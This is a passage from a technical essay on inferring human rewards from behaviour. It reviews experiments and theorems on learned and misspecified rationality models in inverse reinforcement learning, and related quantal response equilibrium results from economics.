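- The sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees that temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.
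- The myopic person looks only a few steps ahead and may never head for the best square.
- The overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- The underconfident person makes needless detours.

Each also has a noisy, Boltzmann-rational version, for a total of twelve. The analyst gets 8,000 demonstrations, each showing the person's full policy on one map, which is more complete than the data anyone has on a real person.

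For the learned planner, Shah and colleagues used a neural network whose layers imitate value iteration, a design introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Levine and Abbeel, 2016). It takes a map and a reward for each square and returns action probabilities. Their version performs just ten rounds of updating, so it can only approximate a perfect planner on a grid this size.

They scored each inferred reward by giving it to an optimal planner and measuring how much true reward the resulting plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Shah told Filan (2020), in a podcast interview, that the score mostly depends on identifying the single best square. A high score therefore doesn't require an accurate reward map, and a score near zero means the inferred reward failed a fairly easy test.

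### Two ways to tie the planner down

All the training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted policy and the person's actual policy, which amounts to maximising the log-likelihood of her choices. The first restriction is that she plans the same way on similar maps, which in practice meant using one network for all 8,000 maps. Shah conceded to Filan that he couldn't state this restriction formally, because a single function can still treat every map differently. He relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

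The assumption of one shared planner is not enough to recover the reward, because a planner that minimises the negative of the true reward also fits every map. Shah and colleagues therefore used two algorithms, each of which adds a different assumption.

Algorithm 1 assumes the analyst knows the person's reward on some maps. It trains the planner network on 7,000 policies with their true rewards, then freezes it. For each of the remaining 1,000 maps, it adjusts the reward by gradient descent until the frozen planner reproduces the person's policy as closely as possible.

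Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal, and needs no known rewards:

1. It simulates 7,000 optimal policies on random maps and trains the network to imitate them.
2. It freezes the network and infers a first estimate of the reward behind each of the 8,000 real demonstrations.
3. It unfreezes the network and trains the planner and all the rewards jointly.

In the third step, only the starting point keeps the planner near the optimum. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption therefore depends on how long the training runs and how large its steps are, and he suggested penalising distance from the optimal planner's weights instead. Shah agreed that this seemed better. He had used a starting point because he thought of it first and it worked reasonably well.

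To test how much the first two steps of Algorithm 2 mattered, Shah and colleagues also ran it without them. They tried coordinate training, which alternates between improving the planner and improving the rewards while holding the other fixed. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person and then froze it. In another version, they replaced the network with soft value iteration, an exact calculation.

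### Did learning the planner help?

Algorithm 1 earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum across the twelve people, and Algorithm 2 earned 86.4%. The frozen Boltzmann planner earned 79.7%, and the frozen optimal planner earned 67.0%.

Most of Algorithm 2's advantage comes from not having to guess whether the person is noisy. For the six people without noise, the frozen optimal planner averages 86.6% and Algorithm 2 averages 87.0%. For the six noisy people, the frozen Boltzmann planner averages 84.8% and Algorithm 2 averages 85.8%. An analyst who already knew whether the person was noisy would have gained at most about one percentage point by learning the planner with Algorithm 2.

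Algorithm 1 gives better evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias. On the two noisy hyperbolic discounters it earned 98.5% and 98.8%, while the frozen Boltzmann planner earned 77.3% and 74.5%.

The network also lowered performance when the person was optimal. Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for exact value iteration. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because they judge this loss to be much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

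### Accuracy and reward side by side

The paper's main text reports that the optimal start is crucial for recovering the reward. Prediction accuracy appears only in the appendix, in a separate table from the reward scores. To measure it, Shah and colleagues kept each inferred reward and its planner, moved the walls, and predicted what the person would do on the new map. The table below combines both sets of results. The average accuracies are simple means of the twelve published figures.

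| Method | Accuracy, optimal person | Reward earned, optimal person | Accuracy, average of twelve | Reward earned, average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen optimal planner | 61.3% | 87.3% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Frozen Boltzmann planner | 59.8% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Coordinate training, optimal start | 62.8% | 86.2% | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Joint training, optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 63.6% | 88.5% | 61.2% | 86.4% |
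| Coordinate training, no optimal start | 63.0% | −4.2% | 61.0% | −3.9% |
| Joint training, no optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% | 69.1% | 2.6% |
| Exact soft value iteration | 25.7% | 98.1% | 24.1% | 71.9% |

(The main text quotes 86.2% as Algorithm 2's score for the optimal person, but in the appendix that figure belongs to coordinate training.)

The two coordinate versions make the cleanest comparison because they use the same network, demonstrations and alternating procedure, and differ only in their starting point. For the optimal person, they predict new moves about equally well, at 62.8% and 63.0%, but one reward scores 86.2% of the maximum and the other scores −4.2%. Across all twelve people, the starting point changes accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and by half a point or less in ten cases, while the better starting point raises the reward score by 82 to 94 points.

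Of the eight methods, joint training without the start predicts best on new maps for each of the twelve people, by at least 4.8 points. An analyst choosing by that accuracy would always pick it, even though acting on the reward it infers earns almost nothing.

Held-out accuracy is a better guide to reward quality among the methods that constrain the planner. For the noisy version of the optimal person, the frozen optimal planner has an accuracy of 56.7%, and its reward earns only 8.5%. The frozen Boltzmann planner, Algorithm 1 and the two versions with an optimal start all have accuracies above 60%, and their rewards earn 88% or more.

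A random reward would earn scores near zero. Shah explained to Filan that the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so optimising an unrelated reward should gain nothing on average. He described the rewards learned without the start as "basically pretty arbitrary".

The networks apparently found rewards that were neither correct nor reversed. A mixture of correct and reversed rewards could also average near zero, but the maps in a run share one planner, so a reversal would normally affect the whole run. If some of the ten runs had recovered the true rewards and others their negatives, the scores would have varied by tens of points, which is far too much for the published margin of ±1.2 on the −4.2% average.

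### How far to trust the numbers

The appendix reports accuracy rather than likelihood, and the two can diverge when several actions are equally good. Suppose the best square lies up and to the right, so both moves are optimal, and the person always goes up. A model that gives "up" a probability of 51% counts as right and one that gives it 49% counts as wrong, although their log-likelihoods differ by only 0.04 nats. Shah and colleagues warn that such ties make high accuracy hard to reach. A flexible network might also gain accuracy by learning how the person breaks ties, which reveals nothing about what she wants. The joint version's lead of about nine points for the optimal person may therefore exaggerate how much better it fits her behaviour.

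Its reward score is also suspicious. The appendix gives 2.6% ± 3.7 for all twelve people, even though the accuracies range from 62.4% to 72.8%. The optimal planner must have behaved in much the same way whichever person's reward it received. That could happen if the reward had barely moved from its initial values, or if a fault in the code had affected every run. The paper doesn't explain the repeated score. It gives the average as 2.6% ± 1.0, but averaging twelve copies of one number doesn't make the number more certain, so ±3.7 is the better margin. The coordinate version's scores vary from −8.7% to −0.8% and look more like a genuine measurement.

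Exact value iteration seems to show the opposite pattern, with the worst predictions and the best reward, but this result is also hard to interpret. With five possible actions, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so its 25.7% accuracy is barely better than chance. Ties can hardly explain this, because guessing between two equally good moves would still be right half the time. The inferred reward may partly encode the routes on the old map. Each reward was inferred from a single map, and Shah and colleagues apparently computed the reward score on that same map. Such a reward would guide an optimal planner well there but badly once the walls had moved, in which case the 98.1% score overstates its quality.

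The exact method also does well only when its assumption about noise is right. It earns 8.7% for the noisy version of the optimal person, almost the same as the frozen optimal planner's 8.5%. Its average of 71.9% over all twelve people is well below Algorithm 2's.

### Why moving the walls did not expose the error

Testing a model on new maps exposes some reward errors. The log-policy reward, for example, records the commuter's past choices, so it fails as soon as roadworks change the roads. But Shah and colleagues moved only the walls and kept each learned planner together with the rewards it had been trained with. An opposite error in the planner can then cancel an error in the reward on every map, so testing on new maps may not expose it.

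Let w be the layout of the walls, r the true reward and p(w, r) the person's real policy. Let g be any reversible way of recoding a reward map, such as shifting every number one square to the right. Define a new planner that applies g before it plans:

p′(w, r) = p(w, g(r)).

If the analyst infers the reward g⁻¹(r), with every number shifted one square to the left, then

p′(w, g⁻¹(r)) = p(w, r) for every w.

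The predictions are perfect no matter where the walls are. But an optimal planner given the same reward map moves to the square to the left of the best one and stays there, earning nothing.

The network could easily learn a recoding like this. Its first layers convert the reward map it receives into an internal "proxy reward", and the later layers plan with the proxy. Shah and colleagues had added a layer to this first part because it helped the network imitate optimal behaviour. They don't report what the conversion looked like after training without the start, so the shifted map only illustrates what could have happened.

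It does help explain why both full algorithms work. In Algorithm 1, the network is trained on true reward maps alongside behaviour, so it has to learn to use the maps in their ordinary form. In Algorithm 2, the planner has already learned from ordinary reward maps before it is fitted to the person's behaviour, and the first estimates of her rewards fit that planner. Joint training could still move the planner towards a different code for rewards, but the reward scores are high, so it probably didn't move far.

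This limits Steinhardt's proposal to judge a latent variable by its predictions in many counterfactual situations. If the analyst changes only the environment, testing on more maps cannot reveal a recoding. The reward score revealed the problem because it tested the inferred reward with a planner other than the learned one. But computing the score required the true reward, which an analyst studying real people does not have.

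### Later checks, and the step to real people

*Supervised Reward Inference* repeated the benchmark over 30 trials, mainly to compare Algorithm 1 with a method that learns to map behaviour directly to rewards, without a planner. It reports only reward scores and omits the versions without an optimal start, so it does not retest the reversal. The evidence for the reversal comes from the ten runs from 2019.

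Shah and colleagues describe their use of simple simulated problems as a core limitation and say the work should eventually move to human data. They chose simulation because it gave them true rewards to check against and far more demonstrations than they could have collected from people.

The assumptions would also be harder to defend with human data. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned on one kind may not carry over to another. Filan objected that many human biases involve false beliefs about the situation, whereas the simulated people all start from a correct map. Shah replied that a planner can include a step that turns a true map into a false one, but he accepted that this is an unnatural way to describe human mistakes.

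Algorithm 1 requires tasks on which the analyst already knows what the person wants. Filan suggested using a design from experimental economics in which researchers pay people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much as one, so the researcher knows the reward up to scale. But people who misjudge small probabilities may not value the tickets that way, so the known rewards would themselves depend on an assumption about rationality.

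## What happens when the rationality model is fixed and wrong

An analyst can prevent absorption by fixing the planner before looking at the data, so that it can't change to compensate for a feature missing from the reward. But nobody is exactly Boltzmann-rational, so the fixed planner will be wrong in some way. Fitting the model can then adjust only the reward, and the planner's error distorts it.

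### A person who sees only the nearer reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied the damage by simulating biased people whose rewards they knew. They started from the Bellman update, the step that value iteration repeats:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

They then changed one part of it at a time.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting person |
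|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann-weighted average | Chooses noisily |
| Probabilities P | Raised to a power n and rescaled | Overestimates her control if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities P | Tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Is an optimist or a pessimist |
| Reward r | Compressed, with extra weight on losses | Is averse to losses |
| Sum of present and future reward | Replaced by a maximum | Cares only about the best moment |
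| Discounting | Lower γ, a limited number of steps, or hyperbolic | Is short-sighted |

The simulated people moved through 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions each. Only 64 rewards were possible, so Chan and colleagues could compute the exact posterior after watching up to 30 steps. They scored it by log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the true reward, so lower is better. Ignoring the behaviour and giving all 64 rewards equal probability scores log 64, or 4.16.

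Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann planner with β = 10 raised the log loss by far more than it varied across correctly modelled biases. For some biases, inference under this assumption gave worse results than keeping the prior.

One example is a small icy grid with two reward squares. A person who plans at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the farther reward were not much larger, so an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that this is the case.

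A simplified version shows how bad this can get. Suppose the near square is worth 1 and the far square 4, and the analyst considers whole numbers from 0 to 4 for each. The person always walks to the near square, and would do so if it had any positive value.

| Analyst's model | Log loss after 1 trip | Log loss after 10 trips |
|---|---|---|
| No inference | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Short-sighted (correct) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
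| Boltzmann, β fixed at 10 | 32.5 | 302 |
| Boltzmann, β either 0.1 or 10, learned | 4.07 | 10.8 |

The correct model learns only that the near square is worth more than 0. The fixed Boltzmann model treats every trip as strong evidence that the near square is better, so more data make its estimate worse. Learning β limits the error, because a low β can explain the trips as chance. But unlike in the example of the procrastinating Alice, it doesn't bring the analyst back to her prior, because here a false reward explains every trip perfectly.

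An analyst who knows the bias can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four rewards, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whatever her reward. The log loss for inferring her reward was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 (log 4) from the prior alone. When she planned three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

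This benefit depends on knowing the horizon exactly. In the random worlds, though, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often beat the Boltzmann model.

### How small an error in the planner is small enough?

Some of these biases were large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct planner guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured the planner's error by its KL divergence from the person's real policy. This is how much lower the average log-likelihood per choice is under the assumed planner than under the real policy, when both use the true reward.

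They first prove that a small divergence does not guarantee accurate reward inference. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed planner and any data set, they can construct a person who stays within any chosen limit on the divergence, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest the model allows.

In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ(1−a)^(1−θ). She likes low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. She is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times as likely as the planner predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. Suppose the interval is 10⁻¹² wide and surrounds 0.999, and the data set is a single choice of 0.999. The analyst infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. Yet the divergence is only about 0.01 nats, because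 the person picks a number in the interval about 6 times in 10,000.

The same figure makes the result less alarming. Hong and colleagues require each recorded action to have the highest probability density, but a narrow spike can meet that requirement and still contain almost no probability. They call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to arise in practice.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two assumptions. Exactly one reward must fit the data best, and the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. Then, on average over data sets,

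‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

In a large sample, the analyst moves from θ* to θ̃ because this raises the likelihood, and the curvature means that a move of length d raises it by at least cd²/2. The likelihood can't rise by more than D, which is the gap between the fit of the assumed planner with the true reward and a perfect fit. Here the reward makes up for an error in the planner, which is the reverse of absorption.

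The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so an analyst has to cut D to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself. The bound also depends heavily on c. For a choice between two options at β = 1, where θ is the difference in their values and p is the probability of choosing one of them, the curvature is p(1 − p). If D is 0.01 and p stays close to 0.5, c is about 0.25 and θ is off by at most 0.28. If p can reach 0.98, c falls to 0.02 and the limit rises to 1.0.

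Concavity can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best if the reward parameter θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have a θ in either range.

They also bound D for particular biases, but these bounds can be too loose to use. With five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 500 nats when the planner assumes γ = 0.98 and the person's γ is 0.97, whereas guessing uniformly among the five actions would lose at most 1.6 nats.

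Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring, because small divergences went with small reward errors in every case. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. This person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the simulated players either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning.

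They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward parameter to infer was the landing pad's position, and the estimate improved as the assumed planner moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy. However, each intermediate planner was a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy, which stood in for the players' true behaviour. Someone improving a model of human behaviour doesn't have the correct policy to mix in, so real progress may be less smooth.

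### Harmless and harmful mistakes

Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward. Suppose the analyst assumes planner f and the person uses planner g. They call f robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. Any reward R₁ that the analyst could infer from the person's policy is then equivalent to the person's true reward R₂. They also require that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one when the person does use f, and that f can produce every policy g can.

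By this standard, a Boltzmann planner tolerates only one error, a wrong β, which just rescales the reward. The person's β may even depend on her reward, but it must be the same in every state. This tolerance therefore doesn't extend to the driver who chooses less reliably late at night.

The Boltzmann planner tolerates more error if the analyst needs only the best policy and not the full ranking. The person then only has to take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Occasional slips are harmless even if they follow a pattern, but a procrastinator who usually waits when she should work still misleads the analyst. A planner that assumes perfect choice does not tolerate any error.

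Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the discount factor (γ) or in the model of what actions lead to can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the opposite ranking. However small the error in γ or the transition probabilities, the analyst can't guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one, a distance equivalent to a 60-degree angle between the standardised rewards as vectors.

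Potential shaping explains the result for γ. Suppose the analyst assumes γ = 0.95 and the commuter's γ is 0.96. The inferred reward could include 950 points for arriving at a café and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.95 these cancel, since 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so they have no effect on the fit. At 0.96 they add up to −10. An assistant that plans with the commuter's own γ would avoid the café because a visit would lose ten points, which is more than the four-point difference between her two routes. Scaling up both terms would increase the error without limit.

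An error in the transition model causes a similar problem. If the model treats an action's two outcomes as equally likely, the inferred reward could assign 1,000 points to one and −1,000 to the other without affecting the fit, because they cancel out. If the real chances are 51% and 49%, the action gains 20 points of expected reward that the person never cared about.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst cases. A single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, but a method that favors small rewards would not add 950 points that don't improve the fit. They suggest restricting the set of rewards to exclude such pairs, though the set must still contain the true reward.

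They also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can almost reverse the inferred ranking, for any planner whose policy varies continuously with the reward. Someone who takes option A 50.5% of the time seems to prefer it, but an error that lowers the figure to 49.5% makes her seem to prefer B. This is less serious than it sounds, because their distance measure ignores how strongly a person wants something, so mistaking a faint preference for its opposite counts as the largest possible error.

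Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward and leaving strong concavity mostly unexamined. They also note that two rewards can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of theorems are compatible. The likelihood is flat along shaping terms, so the strong concavity constant c is 0 in those directions and the bound from Hong and colleagues is infinite. The reward is safe from small planner errors only where the data determine it firmly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) project out the flat directions so that sampling noise can't push the estimate along them.

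### Guessing β too high or too low

A wrong β is harmless only if the whole reward can be rescaled. Suppose a driver's log-odds of taking a route rise by 1 for each minute it saves and by 2 for each euro. An analyst fixes the weight on minutes at 1 and β at 2, double its true value. She then estimates the weight on euros from choices between equally fast routes and gets 1 instead of 2. The model fits these choices perfectly, but her estimate of how much the driver values money relative to time is half the true value.

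Villin and colleagues prove guarantees for using an inferred reward in new environments. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. In their model too, a wrong temperature should only rescale the reward, if the limits on the reward's size allow it. The extra error probably arises because they score the expert at the assumed temperature.

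A Bayesian prior also sets a scale for the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines such a prior with a Boltzmann planner whose β the analyst supplies. In 100 random gridworlds where the simulated experts did follow the Boltzmann rule, with β = 2, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states.

A constructed example suggests that guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. A person whose β is 1 chooses between two options, one of which is worth one point more to them. The analyst starts out thinking that either option is equally likely to be the better one, then sees the person choose once.

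| Assumed β | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (no inference) | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 2.689 |

Halving β loses 0.026 nats, and doubling it loses 0.083. An analyst who guesses too low learns less than she could, but she never does worse than she would without inference. If she guesses far too high, she treats every mistake as a firm preference. Chan and colleagues used a fixed β of 10, which may partly explain why their Boltzmann model could do worse than the prior.

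### What each failure does to the likelihood

Fitting the reward can hide an error in a fixed planner as completely as fitting a flexible planner can hide an error in the reward. In the example of the patient person who chooses between 1 point now and r points later, γ = 0.9 and r = 1. The table compares an analyst who fixes γ at 0.5 with one who learns it. The shortfall is the difference in log-likelihood per choice between the fitted model and one that reproduces how often the person waits.

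| γ | Delays in the data | Inferred r | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Five steps | 18.9 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | One and five steps, equally often | 1.86 | 0.016 |
| Learned | One and five steps, equally often | 1 | 0 |

With a single delay, r can fully compensate for the wrong γ. With two delays, no value of r fits both, and about 240 choices would usually be enough to detect the misfit. A wrong rigid planner therefore tends to produce a detectable misfit once the data vary enough. A flexible planner may not, as when a β that varied from state to state hid the tenant's wish for quiet.

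The analyst also can't tell from a shortfall which part of the model is wrong. With β fixed at its true value of 2, the tenant's distance-only model fell short by 0.253 nats, although the only error was in the reward. Learning the planner's parameters removes the shortfall for both the patient person and the tenant. Learning γ also corrects the patient person's inferred reward, but learning β(s) leaves the tenant's reward incomplete and removes the evidence that anything is missing from it.

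## Restrictions on the rationality model that keep the trade visible

If a fixed rationality model is wrong, it distorts the inferred reward. An unrestricted model can fit the observed behavior under any reward. Most practical models lie in between, so analysts have to decide which restrictions to keep. Game theorists faced the same decision with a model that fit their experimental data very well.

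### A model that can fit any game

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player chooses noisily and responds to expected payoffs that account for everyone else's noise. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995. A player adds a random shock with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action, then takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule. Experimenters fitted QRE to auctions, bargaining and coordination games, often with much better results than Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes. By 2004 some economists wanted QRE to replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

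Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good fit may mean very little. They proved that for any finite game, and any behaviour in which every player sometimes uses every action, some distribution of shocks makes that behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. The proof also covers one person choosing alone.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a simple version of the construction. Suppose someone chooses between options worth 1 and 2 points and takes the worse one 90% of the time. The model adds no shock to the better option and a mean-zero shock to the worse one, which is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The worse option is then worth 3 points 90% of the time, so she takes it that often. Any other probability p can be matched with a shock of +2 with probability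 p and −2p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

These shocks are independent, but their distributions differ. Requiring identical distributions doesn't help if the shocks can be correlated. For example, the better option's shock could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, and the worse option's shock could be that number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Both shocks are then uniform between 0 and 20, yet the worse option's shock is 2 points higher 90% of the time. Subtracting 10 from both gives them mean zero and changes no choices. Haile and colleagues extend both constructions to any number of actions. The constructions fail only if the shocks must be both independent and identically distributed.

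Most applied work assumes this, usually with the Boltzmann form, but the assumption may rule out little behavior. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has an action that looks bad as soon as the opponent's choices are slightly noisy. Once players avoid that action, the Boltzmann version can match almost any split between the other two, as long as a particular one is chosen at least as often as the other. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the range of outcomes a model can produce before treating its fit as a success.

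The payoffs are known in these experiments, but an analyst inferring a reward doesn't know them. Haile and colleagues point out that the analyst then can't learn anything about them from behaviour in a single game. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it doesn't rely on planners that ignore or reverse the reward, because everyone in a QRE maximises their reward plus noise that averages zero.

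Restricting the rationality model helps by making a wrong reward fit worse. In the earlier example, a person picks the better of two options 90% of the time, and the analyst's reward ranks the two options in the wrong order in one decision in ten. This wrong reward scores as well as the correct one if β(s) can have any sign. It scores 0.037 nats per choice lower if β(s) must be at least 0, and 0.146 lower if all decisions share one β. Ignoring the error in estimating β, an analyst would need about 81 choices, on average, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 favoring the correct reward with a non-negative β(s), and about 21 with a shared β.

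### Choosing better actions more often

Goeree and colleagues, responding to an early draft of the proof, define a "regular" QRE by four conditions. Every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. Raising one action's payoff while holding the others fixed makes that action more likely. Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones (monotonicity). In a matching-pennies game with one payoff raised to 9, only a sixth of all possible outcomes satisfy these conditions.

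Monotonicity prevents a planner from explaining a reversed reward by assuming that the person tends to pick what she likes less. In the one-in-ten example, it accounts for the 0.037 nats. But it does little to constrain how much better one option is than another. Velez and Brown (2019) prove in *Empirical equilibrium* that in a single game, any behaviour that uses every action and ranks actions in the same order as their payoffs is a regular QRE. If the commuter takes the motorway 70% of the time, the side road 20% and the ring road 10%, every reward that ranks the routes in that order fits perfectly. The Boltzmann rule with a free β(s) would at least test the ratio of the reward gaps between the routes.

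In *M Equilibrium* (2018), Goeree and Louis keep only the ranking condition, which requires a better option's probability to exceed a worse one's but doesn't specify by how much. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that the resulting sets of predictions can be unrealistically large even in simple games, and they include random behaviour.

Monotonicity can also be false. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points on average. The value of the worst route has a day-to-day variance of 10, while the other two hardly vary. A commuter who sees the day's conditions takes the worst route on about 26% of days, the best on 74%, and the middle one almost never. This example comes from Goeree and colleagues, who put the shares for the worst and best routes near one half, but their variances imply the figures given here. An analyst who assumes monotonicity would conclude that the commuter likes the worst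 route better than the middle one.

Velez and Brown report violations in experimental auctions and note that framing, rounding and concern for other people can cause them. Concern for others is arguably part of what a person wants, so a violation caused by it would be evidence of a missing reward feature.

They also define a weaker condition, under which an action must be at least m times as likely as any action that is no better. Setting m to 1 gives a version of ordinary monotonicity that allows random choice, and setting it to 0 removes the restriction. In the one-in-ten example, relaxing m from 1 to 0.5 cuts the wrong reward's disadvantage from 0.037 to 0.015 nats per choice, and at m = 1/9 the disadvantage disappears.

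Adding assumptions about the noise excludes more rewards but can also exclude real behaviour. In *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019), Velez and Brown consider a player whose three actions have values in the proportions 0, 1 and 3. She might use them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time, which is monotone. No Boltzmann model produces these figures, because it never gives the middle action more than a third. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann noise and inferred the values from her choices would place the middle action 81% of the way from worst to best, when it is 33%. Other noise distributions have similar problems. Velez and Brown prove that, with at least three actions, no set of additive-shock models can guarantee monotone behaviour and also produce every case of it.

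### One noise model for every situation

An analyst can instead assume that the noise is the same in every state, task or game. In the one-in-ten example, this assumption alone produces the full 0.146-nat loss of fit, and the Boltzmann shape adds nothing to it. The analyst's reward always differs by one point between the options, so any shared noise distribution predicts the same mixture of choices every time, and the best-fitting mixture is the overall average of 82%.

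When the gaps vary in size, the inferred value depends on the assumed shape of the noise. The commuter for whom saving ten minutes is worth €5 takes the motorway 88% of the time at a toll of €1 and 8% of the time at €10. With a separate non-negative β for each toll, any value between €1 and €10 fits. If the noise instead has an unknown shape but is the same at both tolls and treats the two routes alike, the value must be below €5.50, because she avoids the €10 toll 92% of the time but accepts the €1 toll only 88% of the time, so €10 must be further from the true value than €1 is. A shared Boltzmann β narrows the range to a single value, €5.

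Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turn shared noise of unknown shape into a statistical test. Their starting point is the expected value of a player's best option, shocks included. This is a convex function of the payoffs, and its slope with respect to one action's payoff is the probability of that action. The slopes of a convex function satisfy a condition called cyclic monotonicity. For any sequence of games that returns to its starting point,

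Σ over games m of Σ over actions j of (uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − uⱼᵐ) πⱼᵐ ≤ 0,

where uⱼᵐ is the expected payoff of action j in game m and πⱼᵐ is its probability. For two games this becomes

Σ over actions j of (uⱼ¹ − uⱼ⁰)(πⱼ¹ − πⱼ⁰) ≥ 0.

Probabilities have to move in the same direction as payoffs overall. If roadworks make the motorway one point worse and leave the other routes alone, yet the motorway's share of trips rises from 70% to 75%, the sum of each route's payoff change times its change in share is −0.05, and the condition fails because the sum is negative. With only two actions, the condition is just that an action never becomes less likely as its advantage grows.

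An analyst inferring a reward can replace the payoffs with the values her candidate reward assigns. If the behaviour then violates the restrictions, no shared noise distribution can reconcile it with that reward, though satisfying them shows only that some distribution could.

Melo and colleagues tested 96 students on four card-matching games with three actions each. They rejected the model on the pooled data, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. Allowing for risk aversion did not change this result. When they tested each student separately, they rejected the model for 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. They may have failed to reject it for many of the other 67 only because the samples were small. The students played only 10 or 20 rounds of a game at a time, and on average 42% of each student's inequalities failed in the raw frequencies.

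Since the experimenters set the payoffs, the pooled rejection probably reflects differences in noise between people. Haile and colleagues cite two other studies that cast doubt on fixed noise. One formally rejected it in auctions, and the other found that it predicted poorly across different games.

Errors may grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which choices were no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred. One rule with this property makes each option's probability proportional to its payoff, so a person takes $2 over $1 two-thirds of the time, and $200 over $100 equally often. An analyst who estimates β from the small choices gets 0.69 per dollar. If she applies that β to the large choices, she infers that the person values $200 only $1 more than $100.

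Haile and colleagues describe a test of fixed noise that doesn't depend on the reward. If each option keeps the same average value and the noise keeps the same distribution, removing one option can't make a remaining option less likely. Suppose the ring road closes, the other routes are no busier than before, and the motorway's share falls from 70% to 65%. No reward can explain this drop with fixed noise, so the rationality model must be wrong. Choices satisfy the full set of such inequalities, applied to every subset of the options, exactly when some model with fixed noise can reproduce them.

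### One reward for people with different noise

If several people want the same thing but differ in skill, the analyst can require a single reward to explain everyone's behavior. The analyst then can't mistake differences in skill for differences in preference.

In Lerner's model, data from one person can't show which of two expressions is the cost and which is the noise. One person's data might yield "effort" and "effort plus twice the closeness to the laptop", and another's might yield "effort" and "effort plus half the closeness". If the two people share a reward but not their noise, the reward must be effort, because it is the only expression they have in common.

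Keeping the trade visible depends on limiting each person's noise. If every person has an unrestricted non-negative β(s), even a shared reward only has to rank the options correctly in each two-option decision.

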